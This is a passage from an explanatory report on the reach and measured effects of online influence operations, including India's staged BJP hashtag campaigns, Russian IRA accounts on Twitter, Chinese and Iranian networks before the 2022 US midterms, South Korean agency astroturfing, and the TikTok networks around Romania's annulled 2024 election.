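It is also unclear how many tweets a hashtag needed to trend. Jakesch and colleagues report that most trended after 5,000 to 10,000 tweets within about half an hour, including retweets and tweets by people who joined in. But the median hashtag in their data had only 5,268 tweets in total. Missing data may explain part of this discrepancy, since they estimate they obtained 50% to 80% of the tweets. They also had only half-hourly snapshots of the trending list, so some hashtags may have started trending earlier, with fewer tweets.

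An earlier campaign seems to have needed far less activity to trend. In February 2018, the actor and BJP member of parliament Paresh Rawal accidentally tweeted a link to one of the documents. The fact-checking site Alt News quotes a trend-tracking account that counted 489 tweets from 473 users in the 34 minutes before that document's hashtag trended in India, though this count may be incomplete.

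### How far the organisers controlled the message

The organisers asked volunteers to alter the tweets slightly, but most people pasted them unchanged, and some evidently did not read them. On 13 February 2019 one of the documents was open to outsiders, and someone changed its praise of the government to criticism. According to Chowdhury (2019), in *BJP Twitter Handles Post Anti Modi Tweets From Edited IT Cell Document*, several BJP accounts posted the edited tweets. A junior finance minister tweeted that "working for the middle class is low on the agenda" of Modi's government. Pratik Sinha, the founder of Alt News, denied hacking the document but said the edits showed that outsiders could decide what ministers tweeted.

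The organisers had less control over the tweets that followed. Jakesch and colleagues found that about 82,200 of the 2.37 million tweets they collected, or 3.5%, used ready-written text. This share understates the organisers' influence, because many of the retweets probably repeated their text. A few very popular hashtags supplied much of the total, so the share in a typical campaign was probably higher. Excluding retweets, about half of the tweets in the known campaigns were duplicates.

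They used this repetition to look for other campaigns. All the known campaigns contained more than 20% duplicates, while hashtags named after India's 50 largest cities almost never did. Among hashtags that at least five known participants had used, 1,131 exceeded 20% and 624 exceeded 35%. City names are an easy comparison because people tweet about Mumbai for many reasons, whereas independent supporters of a party might well copy the same slogan, so the 35% threshold seems safer.

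BJP supporters continued to use the method after the election. *Unraveling the Dynamics of Television Debates and Social Media Engagement* (2024) identifies seven later hashtags that they promoted in the same way, all linked to debates on an Indian news show. Six of them trended the same day. BOOM, another fact-checking site, reported that Congress had also used planned mass tweeting around elections in Gujarat. In February 2019, DFRLab found small groups of bots that posted thousands of tweets an hour, some for Modi and some against him.

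### Whether this was inauthentic

The volunteers used their own accounts, and the researchers found no mention of payment. Most of them probably believed what they posted. People at a political rally also chant slogans that someone else wrote, as Jakesch and colleagues point out, and this doesn't make their support fake.

The campaigns were not very secret either. The BJP's official Narendra Modi app offered anyone who installed it the pre-written tweets for 42 of the 75 campaigns. Joyojeet Pal, who studies Indian politicians on Twitter, told Quartz that researchers and journalists had long known about the practice.

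Anyone who walks past a rally can see that a party organised it, but the trending list showed only a hashtag and was supposed to reflect organic growth. The organisers' request to vary the wording suggests that they wanted the tweets to look independent. The organisers were also largely anonymous, because WhatsApp identified them only by phone number. One number sent 42 of the campaign messages, and their timing suggested automation.

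The rally comparison therefore fits the individual tweets, since each was a reasonably good sign of what one volunteer thought, even if someone else had written it. It doesn't fit the trend, because the hashtag's sudden rise was a poor sign of how many people had decided to talk about the subject that morning.

Twitter's rules could support either view, because they banned coordinating with others for "artificial engagement or amplification" but allowed people to coordinate in support of a cause. In February 2020, Twitter suspended or restricted about 70 accounts that promoted Michael Bloomberg's US presidential campaign, Deccan Herald reported. Some belonged to campaign workers who earned $2,500 a month, according to FOX 5 DC's *Twitter suspends 70 Bloomberg-boosting accounts posting identical messages of support*.

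Payment makes a campaign look less authentic, but parties can reward volunteers too. South First's *1.5 lakh WhatsApp groups, influencers* (2024) describes an app run by another Indian party, the TDP, that rewards its roughly 250,000 users for spreading the party's content.

X's current rules, *Authenticity* (2025), forbid repeatedly posting identical text but still allow "authentically coordinating" for a cause. Volunteers who pasted tweet after tweet would probably break these rules. Rewording each tweet might keep them within the rules, but it also makes a campaign harder to recognise. Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" only for operations in which false identities are central, which would seem to exclude the Indian volunteers.

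Software has so far had only limited success in separating authentic from inauthentic coordination, according to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025).

### Government supporters in Iran

Researchers who look only for bots can miss campaigns like these. Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues (2026) argue this in *It is not all automated and false*, a study of how government supporters on Persian Twitter tried to suppress a protest movement in Iran. Mahsa Amini's death in police custody in September 2022 had set off huge protests there.

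Researchers collected tweets from the first two months that had received more than 1,000 likes in a day, and identified 1,388 of the accounts that posted them as pro-government. They judged that about 84% of these accounts were probably not part of an inauthentic coordinated campaign, and that only 4% were fake. The accounts' most common tactic was abuse, at almost 40%, compared with about 8% for false information.

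Kermani and colleagues conclude that bots played a negligible role, but their sample can't establish this because it includes only accounts that posted very popular tweets. It would miss bots that only retweeted or liked other people's messages, just as a list of popular authors would miss the Italian squad. Bots could also have supplied some of the likes that put tweets into the sample. The coders could not identify the people behind 42% of the accounts, so the finding that most were real individuals is uncertain.

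The researchers nevertheless believe the activity was highly organised. In some cases, a prominent account posted a message and lesser-known accounts copied it. In others, many people posted differently worded tweets on the same theme, such as requests to recite a blessing on the Prophet. The researchers call this "idea astroturfing" and suggest organisers supplied the theme and let people write their own text.

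If the researchers are right, a search for duplicate tweets would miss such a campaign. But religious supporters of the government might post blessings without instructions, and the researchers had no evidence comparable to the Indian WhatsApp messages. Their claim of a highly organised campaign is also hard to reconcile with their own judgement that most of the accounts were probably not coordinated. The study gives better evidence that real people did much of the visible activity than that somebody directed them.

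### Why staged hashtags make a natural experiment

Staged trends also help measure what the trending list itself adds, which is normally very difficult. When a football final trends, more people tweet about it afterwards, but many of them would have done so anyway because they were watching the match.

Schlessinger and colleagues therefore used the 75 Indian hashtags and 418 of the Turkish ones from July 2019. Organisers had started these hashtags to make them trend, so no outside event, such as a match, should explain a sudden rise in tweets. The researchers could also remove the planted tweets, which they recognised by the ready-written texts in India and the random words in Turkey. The remaining tweets should mostly have been other people's reactions. This is a natural experiment because the researchers could use the hashtags almost as if they had staged them.

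The assumption is safer for Turkey than for India, because many of the Indian hashtags promoted BJP events or initiatives, such as a politician's visit, which could have led people to tweet even without the list.

The researchers then separated people who found a hashtag through the trending list from those who found it through accounts they followed. Suppose Ben tweets a hashtag at 9:10, and Anna, who follows him, tweets it at 9:20. The researchers count Anna as exposed through her network. If Carla also tweets it at 9:20 but follows nobody who has used it, they assume she found it on the trending list.

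They then counted tweets by people like Carla in five-minute periods and estimated how much the number jumped when the hashtag reached the list. In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected tweets) = hashtag's usual level + λ × trending + time trend + effect of friends' tweets

"Trending" is 1 if the hashtag is on the list and 0 if it is not, so being on the list multiplies the number of tweets by e^λ. In the Turkish data λ was 0.823, and e^0.823 is about 2.28, so the number of tweets rose by 128%.

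| | Turkey | India |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtags | 418 | 75 |
| Increase in tweets by people like Carla | 128% | 66% |
| 95% confidence interval | 72% to 201% | 16% to 137% |

The percentages and intervals are calculated from the paper's coefficients and standard errors. The Indian estimate is less certain because the researchers did not know exactly when each hashtag began to trend. The figure in the table assumes the earliest possible time. When they left out the whole hour in which the hashtag could have started trending, the estimate was similar, at 69%, but the interval ran from −8% to 211%. The Indian data alone therefore don't rule out that the trending list had no effect.

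### One extra tweet a minute

Schlessinger and colleagues summarise the increase as 60% to 130% within five minutes, which is only about one extra tweet a minute. The percentages are high because there were so few such tweets beforehand. For example, a hashtag that goes from five tweets in five minutes to ten has increased by 100%.

The effect also faded quickly. The number of tweets was growing before a hashtag reached the trending list, but afterwards the growth stopped or reversed. The Indian hashtags stayed on the list for about ten hours and collected an average of 42,400 tweets. Even if the list had added one tweet a minute for all ten hours, that would have been 600 tweets, or 1.4% of the average total.

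A higher position on the trending list made little measurable difference. In Turkey, reaching the top ten added about 4% to the effect of being on the list, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only 89 of the hashtags entered the top 50 and the top ten at different times, so data for this comparison were limited.

The true effect could be larger, because the method assumes that everyone sees everything posted by the accounts they follow. As soon as the BJP's national account used a hashtag, its millions of followers counted as exposed through their network, even if they later found the hashtag on the trending list. In the Indian data, 2.5% of users counted as having come through the list, and another 16% tweeted after exactly one account they followed had used the hashtag. If the list had prompted all of that 16% as well, its share would rise to 18.5%.

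The estimate could also be too high. Some people may have found the hashtag in Twitter's ranked feed, through an account they did not follow. An Indian volunteer who learned of a hashtag on WhatsApp and wrote an original tweet could look like Carla. So could a Turkish customer who had paid for a trend and began tweeting as soon as it appeared. Such volunteers and customers would tend to post at about the time the hashtag trended, so their tweets could account for part of the jump.

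Schlessinger and colleagues consider their estimate conservative on balance, and conclude that the trending list cannot make a hashtag hugely popular by itself. They disclose that one of them was a paid consultant to Twitter while the team revised the paper. The small absolute effect fits the Turkish café advertisement that trended without anyone joining in. But this effect is an average, and it varies widely between hashtags. Many of the Turkish hashtags were advertisements for things like gambling sites. A slogan that people already care about could gain much more.

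### New parts of the network

The participants who seem to have come through the list were less active than the others and had fewer followers. But in India, about 40% of their followers were exposed to the hashtag through them, compared with about 20% for participants who came through their network. The list therefore helped the hashtags reach people outside the tightly connected circle of BJP supporters.

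This doesn't mean the newcomers reached more people. Exposing 40% of 100 followers reaches 40 people, while exposing 20% of 1,000 reaches 200. The newcomers' audience may still have been more valuable to the organisers, because a party gains little by showing its slogans to people who already support it. But the study counted people as exposed if they followed someone who tweeted the hashtag. It did not measure whether they read it or were undecided voters.

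### Silent readers and the press

Tweet counts leave out people who saw a hashtag on the trending list but did not tweet it, including those who liked or retweeted someone else's tweet. They also don't measure any change in what readers thought other people cared about, which was presumably much of the campaigns' purpose. Twitter did not publish figures on who saw each trend.

People who only read tweets could easily outnumber those who post them. HuffPost India quotes the co-founder of an analytics firm as saying that one political hashtag reached more than 3.6 million people in two days, through about 2,800 posts by 1,787 users. This figure may count everyone who could have seen the posts. But even if only one in a hundred did, that would be 36,000 people, or about 20 for every user who posted.

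Newspapers and websites can also spread a hashtag beyond Twitter. HuffPost India reported that many mainstream media companies were covering Twitter trends, and Jakesch and colleagues found press coverage of 32 of the 75 campaigns. They did not estimate how much of that coverage the trending list caused. Journalists might have written about a prime minister's visit or a new government programme anyway, but a story about a hashtag's popularity would have given readers who never used Twitter the impression that the public was excited about the visit or programme.

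## Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations on Twitter: how many people they reached and whether views changed

For most operations, researchers know what the accounts posted but not whether it changed anyone's mind. The main exception is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St Petersburg organisation closely linked to the Russian government. Its staff posed as Americans on Twitter before and after the 2016 presidential election, and ran the account TEN_GOP as the supposed voice of Tennessee Republicans. By January 2018 Twitter had linked 3,814 accounts to the agency, according to *The Twitter Exploit* (2018), a University of Wisconsin–Madison report. Two research teams compared surveys of Twitter users with records of such accounts to test whether the users' views had changed.

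### What Twitter users could have seen in 2016

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov asked them about politics in April 2016 and just before the presidential election, then asked how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these users followed and identified those from accounts Twitter later linked to foreign operations. These data show which posts could have appeared in a user's feed, but not which ones the user read.

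About 63% of the Twitter users surveyed by Eady and colleagues could have seen at least one Russian post in the eight months before the election, which they estimate is equivalent to 32 million Americans. But 1% of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the potential views, and 10% accounted for 98%. The paper's totals imply that those 15 people could have seen an average of more than 30,000 Russian posts each, or over 130 a day. The 90% with the least exposure could have seen an average of about ten each over the whole period.

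Large view counts can therefore mislead. Twitter reported 288 million views of Russian posts between September and mid-November 2016. If those views were as concentrated as they were in the survey, about 200 million of them came from 1% of users.

Even the average respondent had far more political content from other sources:

| Source of posts | Average per person per day, last month of the campaign | Share of potential views that went to the top 1% of respondents |
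|---|---|---|
| National news media | 106 | 24% |
| Politicians and candidates | 35 | 37% |
| Russian accounts | 4 | 70% |

The median number of posts from Russian accounts was zero, so in a typical week of that month most people had none in their feeds. Those who did were mostly Republicans, and people who called themselves strong Republicans could have seen about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

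Few people followed the Russian accounts directly. People mostly saw their posts because someone they followed had retweeted them, and by election day retweets accounted for 75% to 80% of potential views. Only 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian posts in people's feeds. If the 1% applies to the 3,814 accounts Twitter identified, about 38 accounts supplied nearly all of the operation's reach. But these accounts wrote or shared posts that many real users chose to retweet, whereas the bots in the Italian squad mainly retweeted politicians.

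### Attitudes and votes

Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers before and near the end of the campaign. The questions covered the person's own ideology, how far apart the candidates seemed, and eight issues, such as Trump's border wall. Changes in answers did not differ measurably between people with more Russian posts in their feeds and those with fewer.

A result can be statistically insignificant because the study was too small to detect an effect, so the researchers also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they ruled out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, for example, this would exclude an average shift of more than 6 points but not one of 3 points.

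Eady and colleagues estimated a vote shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. They compare this with his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they call his closest win. Michigan and Pennsylvania were closer, but with a uniform swing Clinton would also have needed Wisconsin to win the election.

At the top of the interval, a shift of 0.78 points among Twitter users would have changed the overall margin by about 0.33 points (0.78 × 2 × 0.21), if they voted at the same rate as everyone else. The factor of 2 is there because someone who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, and the 0.21 because only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. A change of 0.33 points is less than half of Wisconsin's margin, but it would have been enough to change the result in Michigan, which Trump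 won by 0.23 points.

This calculation allows only for chance error. A more serious problem is that exposure was not random. Most of the Russian posts appeared in the feeds of strong Republicans, and people who already plan to vote for Trump cannot move much further towards him. The study therefore provides little evidence of how undecided voters would have reacted to the same posts. Fifteen people are also too few to show what very heavy exposure does.

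The results apply only to Twitter. The study did not cover hacked documents or Facebook, which estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content there over two years. Still, the study is much better evidence about opinion than the models of the 2016 debate, which assumed that every post changes its readers' views, because Eady and colleagues checked for such changes and didn't find any.

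### People who interacted with Russian accounts in 2017

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, studied people's interactions with Russian accounts rather than just whether Russian posts appeared in their feeds. They used two surveys, from October and November 2017, of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter identified 4,256 Internet Research Agency accounts for them, so they could see who had followed one of these accounts, liked or retweeted its posts, or followed someone who mentioned it.

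About 19% of the respondents had interacted with a Russian account in one of these ways. Bail and colleagues found no substantial effect on any of six measures, including feelings about the other party, political ideology and the number of political accounts people followed.

However, the main test included only 44 people who first interacted with a Russian account between the two surveys, compared with 1,106 who never had. A simple comparison of groups this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, and most political advertising has much smaller effects than that. The study can therefore rule out a dramatic change within a month, but not a modest one.

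The comparison group may also have seen Russian posts. In 2016, people came across IRA messages mainly through other users' retweets, but Twitter had deleted these retweets, so the researchers could not count them. If many people in the comparison group had seen them, the measured difference between the groups would be too small.

To get a larger sample, Bail and colleagues used YouGov's records from February 2016 to April 2018. This gave them 213 people who had interacted with a Russian account, including 67 who had done so at least three times. They again found no effect. But the only attitude they could measure over this period was people's position on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, so they could have missed even a large increase in anger at the other party.

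The people most likely to interact with the Russian accounts were interested in politics, used Twitter often and mainly followed politicians of their own party. Such people rarely change their minds. Even for them, these accounts made up only about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

Some studies found no change, but *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes a working paper in which users contacted by IRA bots later changed how often they tweeted and the tone of their tweets. Its authors call this a correlation. The bots may have contacted people who were already becoming more active, and people can change how they tweet without changing what they believe.

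### Russian accounts in the news

Bail and colleagues say they could not test whether the accounts influenced journalists or candidates. People who had never seen a Russian account on Twitter could still read its tweets in a newspaper. If such articles changed opinions, they would have done so among people with and without Russian posts in their feeds, so comparing the two groups could miss the effect.

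*The Twitter Exploit* searched 33 large American news outlets for the 100 IRA accounts with the most retweets. Between January 2015 and September 2017, 32 of the outlets published at least one tweet from these accounts, in a total of 116 articles. The exception was Vice, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Five accounts, including TEN_GOP, made up 78% of the references, so only a few of the agency's thousands of accounts got much press attention.

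Journalists quoted tweets from Russia's Internet Research Agency mainly for opinion rather than facts. *The Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, by Lukito, Suk and colleagues, found that 64% of the articles quoting the tweets used them as a source of opinion, and that only 5% of the tweets contained misinformation. Most of the tweets appeared as the voice of ordinary people, usually alongside other tweets meant to represent public sentiment. Liberal and conservative outlets both mostly quoted accounts posing as conservatives, liberal outlets to criticise them and conservative outlets to applaud them.

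Some of the tweets were not political. CNN (2018) describes how publishers embedded light-hearted tweets by @wokeluisa without checking who ran the account. This made the account more credible and helped it find an audience for its political messages.

According to The Star's *How the Kremlin tried to pose as US news sites on Twitter* (2017), the agency also ran dozens of accounts posing as local American news sources, which had more than half a million followers between them. More than 100 outlets published stories containing these accounts' names, and a senior presidential aide tweeted some of them.

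These findings support the argument that influence operations can work through journalists and prominent users. Before the 2022 midterms, ODNI (2022), the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, similarly warned that people who unwittingly share foreign narratives were "compounding their overall reach". But the findings measure only visibility, and even that may have been modest. The 116 articles average about one per outlet every nine months, although a search for all the agency's accounts would have found more.

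It is also unclear how different the articles would have been without the Russian tweets. A journalist who wanted an angry tweet from a Trump supporter could easily have found one from a real supporter. The Russian accounts probably mattered more in the 12% of articles (about 14) in which one of the accounts was the only source of news. Many of the articles could not have influenced the 2016 vote, because press attention to the accounts peaked in early 2017.

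Eady and colleagues suggest that the operation's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which could have reduced their trust in elections. They did not test this, but it is plausible and would not require the posts to have persuaded anyone.

### Six networks before the 2022 midterms

On 26 October 2022, Twitter gave researchers data on six networks of fake accounts that it had removed before the US midterm elections. In *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022) report that three of the networks had technical links to China and three to Iran. They caution that operators can fake these links, and that even a correct location does not prove government involvement.

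| Network | Technical link | Accounts | Tweets | Likes received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-China network | China | 1,872 | 310,043 | not given |
| Conservative #LeadFromWithin | China | 22 | 255,604 | 486,189 |
| EvenPolitics | Iran | 37 | 109,410 | not given |
| Follow Back Resistance | Iran (and Israel) | 16 | 24,579 | 1,359,772 |
| 10Votes | Iran | 5 | 5,832 | not given |
| Florida Anti-Rubio | China | 3 | 396 | not given |

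Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) had no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements.

When engagement is this uneven, almost no tweets get close to the average number of likes. Suppose an account posts 100 tweets, of which 84 get no likes, 15 get two each and one gets 970. The average is ten likes, but the median is zero, and without the one popular tweet the average falls to 0.3. Likewise, the likes in the table average at least 2.6 per tweet across the six real networks, although the median tweet had none. Follow Back Resistance averaged 55 likes per tweet, compared with about 2 for #LeadFromWithin, which posted ten times as much.

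One account may explain much of that difference. @AliciaSmith987, which posed as an American liberal, had 24,319 followers and several dozen tweets with more than 5,000 engagements each. The network's accounts used hashtags that invite opponents of Trump to follow one another, a quick way for a new account to gain a real audience. An operation's success can thus depend on one or two accounts, which researchers would miss if they looked only at the average account or tweet.

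The share of tweets without likes makes the networks look less successful than they were, because the total includes retweets, and Twitter credits likes on those to the original author. The data seem to follow this rule. #LeadFromWithin retweeted Donald Trump Jr. 2,741 times, and if the likes on his tweets had been counted, its total would almost certainly have been far higher than 486,189. Many of the 592,333 tweets may therefore have been retweets that could not receive likes. These retweets show that the accounts tried to amplify other people, but not whether they succeeded.

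DiResta and colleagues also don't report how many likes comparable tweets by ordinary users received. Many ordinary tweets get none, so the 84% alone does not show that the networks did worse than ordinary users. The researchers' conclusion that the networks had little reach is still reasonable, since real politicians and activists dominated the discussions the networks joined.

The five accounts of the 10Votes network received some attention that likes would not reveal. Its main account, 10Votes81, looked like a progressive campaign group and endorsed candidates. It had only 2,244 followers, and none of its own tweets had more than 612 engagements. John Fetterman, who was running for the Senate in Pennsylvania, still thanked it for its support in a reply, though DiResta and colleagues describe such replies as mostly routine. A candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement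 on Facebook, and a Washington television station quoted one of its tweets. A small group can therefore reach politicians and journalists directly, particularly in local races where endorsements are scarce, but these examples do not show whether any voters noticed.

DiResta (2026) returned to these networks in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, after X disclosed a much larger group of suspected Chinese accounts. She argues that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", and the account numbers in the table support her. The 16 accounts of Follow Back Resistance received almost three times as many likes as the 22 accounts of #LeadFromWithin, and the largest network's posts about American elections drew little engagement.

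### Agents, office hours and identical tweets

The most detailed account of how an operation works comes from South Korea. Before the 2012 presidential election, agents of the National Intelligence Service used Twitter to support the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. Prosecutors later found lists of the accounts in the agents' emails. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) could therefore study accounts known to be part of the operation, without relying on a bot detector or on Twitter's judgement.

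The lists contained 716 accounts. Agents met every day to receive instructions, then went to internet cafés to post. Many created one or two main accounts and used their other accounts to retweet them. Almost half of the operation's tweets were retweets, often of a colleague's account or another of the agent's own accounts.

The agents had to report how many tweets they had sent and how many followers they had gained. This gave them little reason to write convincing messages, and many pasted the same text into several accounts. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The organisers (the principals) could easily count tweets but not judge how persuasive they were, so the agents (the people doing the work) could get away with little effort.

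The operation's impact was small. In a 10% sample of Korean tweets, its known accounts received about 50,000 retweets, a tiny fraction of the total, and about 40% of these came from within the operation. The accounts averaged 69 retweets each, compared with 8 for regular users and 8,400 for opinion leaders. Even without the internal retweets, they averaged more than regular users, although the people running them posted as part of their job. Keller and colleagues also found no sign that regular users adopted the operation's favourite keywords or retweeted its favourite commentators more while it was running.

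Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, tested whether other operations leave similar traces. They applied the same method to the operations that Twitter had disclosed by February 2021 and that had posted at least 50,000 tweets. The method links two accounts if they post the same text within a minute of each other, or if they repeatedly retweet the same message within a minute. On average, 74% of an operation's accounts had at least one such link.

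The method found more than 80% of the accounts in the IRA's American operation and wrongly flagged about 1% of equally active ordinary users. This false-positive rate would probably be higher in a large debate, because one match is enough to flag an account and a larger group offers more chances of a match. Twitter might also have used similar methods to find the operations, which would make the test partly circular. However, GESIS's *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (2019), a summary of earlier work by the same team, suggests that Twitter had not looked for identical tweets in this way. The South Korean accounts avoid this problem because prosecutors found them.

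Many operations also posted mainly during working hours and less on days off, which meant Fridays for some operations linked to Muslim-majority countries. Ordinary users were more active in the evening. The operations' schedule fits paid staff better than volunteers or fully automatic bots, although an operator can program a bot to post only during working hours.

Operations can change their methods. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* found that Chinese and Iranian accounts disclosed in 2019 rarely shared the same links at almost the same time. Groups disclosed in 2020 and 2021 did so about as much as the Russian accounts had. Looking only for near-simultaneous posts would have missed many of the earlier accounts.

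### Who writes and who amplifies

Twitter used to reveal which app had sent each tweet. Pote, Flammini and Menczer used this information in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) to study 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. They kept 496 apps, each used by 5 to 500 accounts, and grouped those with similar names or shared accounts. They also grouped accounts that used the same apps.

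Some groups mainly wrote tweets and others almost exclusively retweeted:

| Group | Accounts | Retweets as a share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Apps named "erased" plus a number, in about a dozen operations | 1,453 | 0.4% |
| Apps that posted religious messages in Arabic-language operations | 459 | 0% |
| Accounts using one social media management tool in Ecuador | 260 | 54% |
| Apps with the names of Venezuelan political groups | 28 | 82% |
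| Apps in one part of the Russian operation | 851 | 96% |
| Five apps in another part of the Russian operation | 12 | 100% |

The last group closely resembles a bot squad. Its 12 accounts only retweeted, and the activity of four of its five apps rose and fell in the same hours, which suggests that one operator controlled them. They retweeted real news organisations such as *Time* and *The Guardian*, as well as fake local outlets with names like TodayPittsburgh. The real news may have made the accounts look normal. Operators evidently considered a dozen amplifiers worth running, but Pote and colleagues did not measure how many people saw the retweets, so it is unclear whether they were effective.

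Other operations kept their groups apart. Two groups of Russian accounts, with 139 and 58 members, promoted the same invented disasters but had no accounts in common. Pote and colleagues think this was meant to keep one group's discovery from exposing the other. The "erased" apps suggest the opposite arrangement, in which unrelated customers rented the same posting service, but the researchers could not confirm this because the apps no longer exist.

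Original tweets and replies made up 78% of the posts in these data, but this does not show that operations mostly write their own material, because the researchers excluded apps with more than 500 users. That removed Twitter's official apps, which people would normally use to retweet by hand.

Some IRA staff on Reddit specialised too. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) divided 99 of the agency's Reddit accounts into three groups by behaviour. Fifty mainly started new discussions, 31 mainly posted the first comment in a thread or other comments directly below a post, and 18 behaved more like ordinary users. All three groups rarely replied to other people's comments. It seems they wanted to be seen but had little interest in conversation.

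These accounts were most active between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, which is morning on the American east coast. Schneider and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to influence the day's discussions early. It was also mid-afternoon in St Petersburg, so the accounts may have been most active then because their operators were at work.

### How much was automated

None of these studies gives a reliable figure for the share of automated accounts. Twitter listed 50,258 automated accounts linked to Russia separately from the 3,814 accounts it connected to the IRA, and it seems to have considered the IRA accounts mostly human-run. Schoch and colleagues write that automated accounts make up only a small part of such campaigns, but they base this on the South Korean case.

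The distinction between people and bots is not very clear. More than half of the identical tweets appeared in the same second, because agents wrote or chose a message and then used TweetDeck, an app that can post from several accounts at once. On Reddit, the Russian accounts posted again within a minute 25% of the time, compared with 13% for ordinary users, which could mean that either scripts or staff with prepared text were running the accounts.

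Pote and colleagues found clearer signs of automation, such as apps that turned news feeds into tweets and a website where anyone could create a bot. But people also use apps to schedule their own posts, so counting the accounts that used one doesn't give the number of bots. Outsiders can no longer study this in the same way because X has stopped showing which app sent a post.

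## Romania, 2024: fake engagement on TikTok and an annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom few Romanians had heard of a month earlier, won the first round of the presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. He had campaigned almost entirely online, mainly on TikTok, and declared that he spent nothing. Twelve days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, partly because of intelligence documents about the accounts that had promoted him.

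The court had confirmed the result on 2 December, and the run-off between Georgescu and the pro-European candidate Elena Lasconi was due on 8 December. President Klaus Iohannis declassified the documents on 4 December. Complaints asking for an annulment reached the court the next day (Verfassungsblog, 2024), but the court ruled on its own initiative on 6 December (Dobrescu, 2025).

Romanians voted again in May 2025. The election commission refused to register Georgescu, and the court upheld the refusal. George Simion, who led the nationalist party AUR, lost the second round to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest.

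### What the intelligence service alleged

The Romanian Intelligence Service made the most specific allegations in its *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). It described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts directly associated with Georgescu's campaign. It said 797 of them were created in 2016 and did almost nothing until 11 November 2024, about two weeks before the vote, when the whole network became fully active. TikTok did not reach Europe until 2018, but the service said people abroad could already open accounts through a virtual private network (Lupășteanu, 2024, *PresidentialElections2024/SRI specifications regarding TikTok network*).

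The service found no shared internet addresses among the accounts and therefore considered it impossible to link them to one network, according to *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign digital interference. But 25,000 people using their own phones would probably also have mostly separate addresses. The service did not explain how it knew that the accounts belonged together, and real supporters also become more active in the last two weeks of a campaign.

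It also wrote that the TikTok campaign had ensured Georgescu's victory, citing his rise in the polls from under 1% at the start of November to 10.6% on 20 and 21 November. The rise coincided with the campaign, but this does not show that the campaign caused it. According to the Polish research institute OSW (2024), the documents suggested that a foreign state was involved but pointed to Russia only indirectly.

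### Comments from accounts with three followers

In three statements, the last of them on 7 January 2025, TikTok (2024) described what it had removed. Six of the networks specifically targeted Romanians:

| Accounts | Followers | Operated from | Promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,217 | 70,800 | Turkey | mainly AUR, and Georgescu to a smaller extent |
| 78 | 1,781 | Romania | Georgescu |
| 68 | 2 | Moldova | the Social Democratic Party |
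| 22 | not given | Romania | criticism of the government |
| 21 | 123 | Romania | Nicolae Ciucă and his party, the PNL |
| 12 | 1,704 | Romania | Mircea Geoană, an independent |

The largest network mainly posted comments, not videos. Somebody had bought the comments from a seller of fake engagement, but TikTok did not know who. TikTok gave no dates for the comments, so some may have concerned the parliamentary election of 1 December.

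The number of accounts is close to the 25,000 alleged by the intelligence service, but the two networks may not be the same. On 7 December, TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a 25,000-account network linked to Georgescu's campaign. *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report by Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee, cites this reply as evidence against the allegation. However, TikTok sent that reply ten days before it disclosed the first 4,453 accounts of the largest network and a month before it disclosed the rest. The later discovery doesn't confirm the allegation either, because that network mainly promoted a rival party.

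Romanian prosecutors have described a network of more than 20,000 accounts, created in 2022 and 2023, that posted over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu, or about 105 each. *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) reports, based on leaked case documents, that computers in Turkey controlled the network and that its operators registered the accounts with addresses from rambler.ru, a Russian email service. This is probably the network that TikTok found. The email addresses are weak evidence of Russian direction, since people outside Russia can use the service too. The prosecutors list the intelligence service's 25,000 accounts as a second network, but if the two share accounts, adding their totals would count some accounts twice.

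Some suspicious accounts were much more visible. In late November and early December, Democracy Reporting International's *Skirting the Rules* flagged 95 accounts that seemed to impersonate Georgescu or use fake engagement, and TikTok removed 83 of them. Several had gained thousands of followers within days, but these checks came after the first round.

Fake engagement is also very cheap. Šlerka's colleagues paid less than €3 for 1,000 likes on a cat video, using a website that prosecutors linked to the campaign. The likes arrived within minutes. TikTok said it had blocked nearly 45 million fake likes in Romania between September and early December. That figure covers all kinds of content, and the blocked likes could not have helped anyone.

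### When strangers see a video through recommendations

On Twitter in the 2010s, an account with three followers could reach very few people with a retweet. TikTok's main feed recommends videos largely based on users' past behaviour, so someone can see a candidate every day without following him or anyone who supports him.

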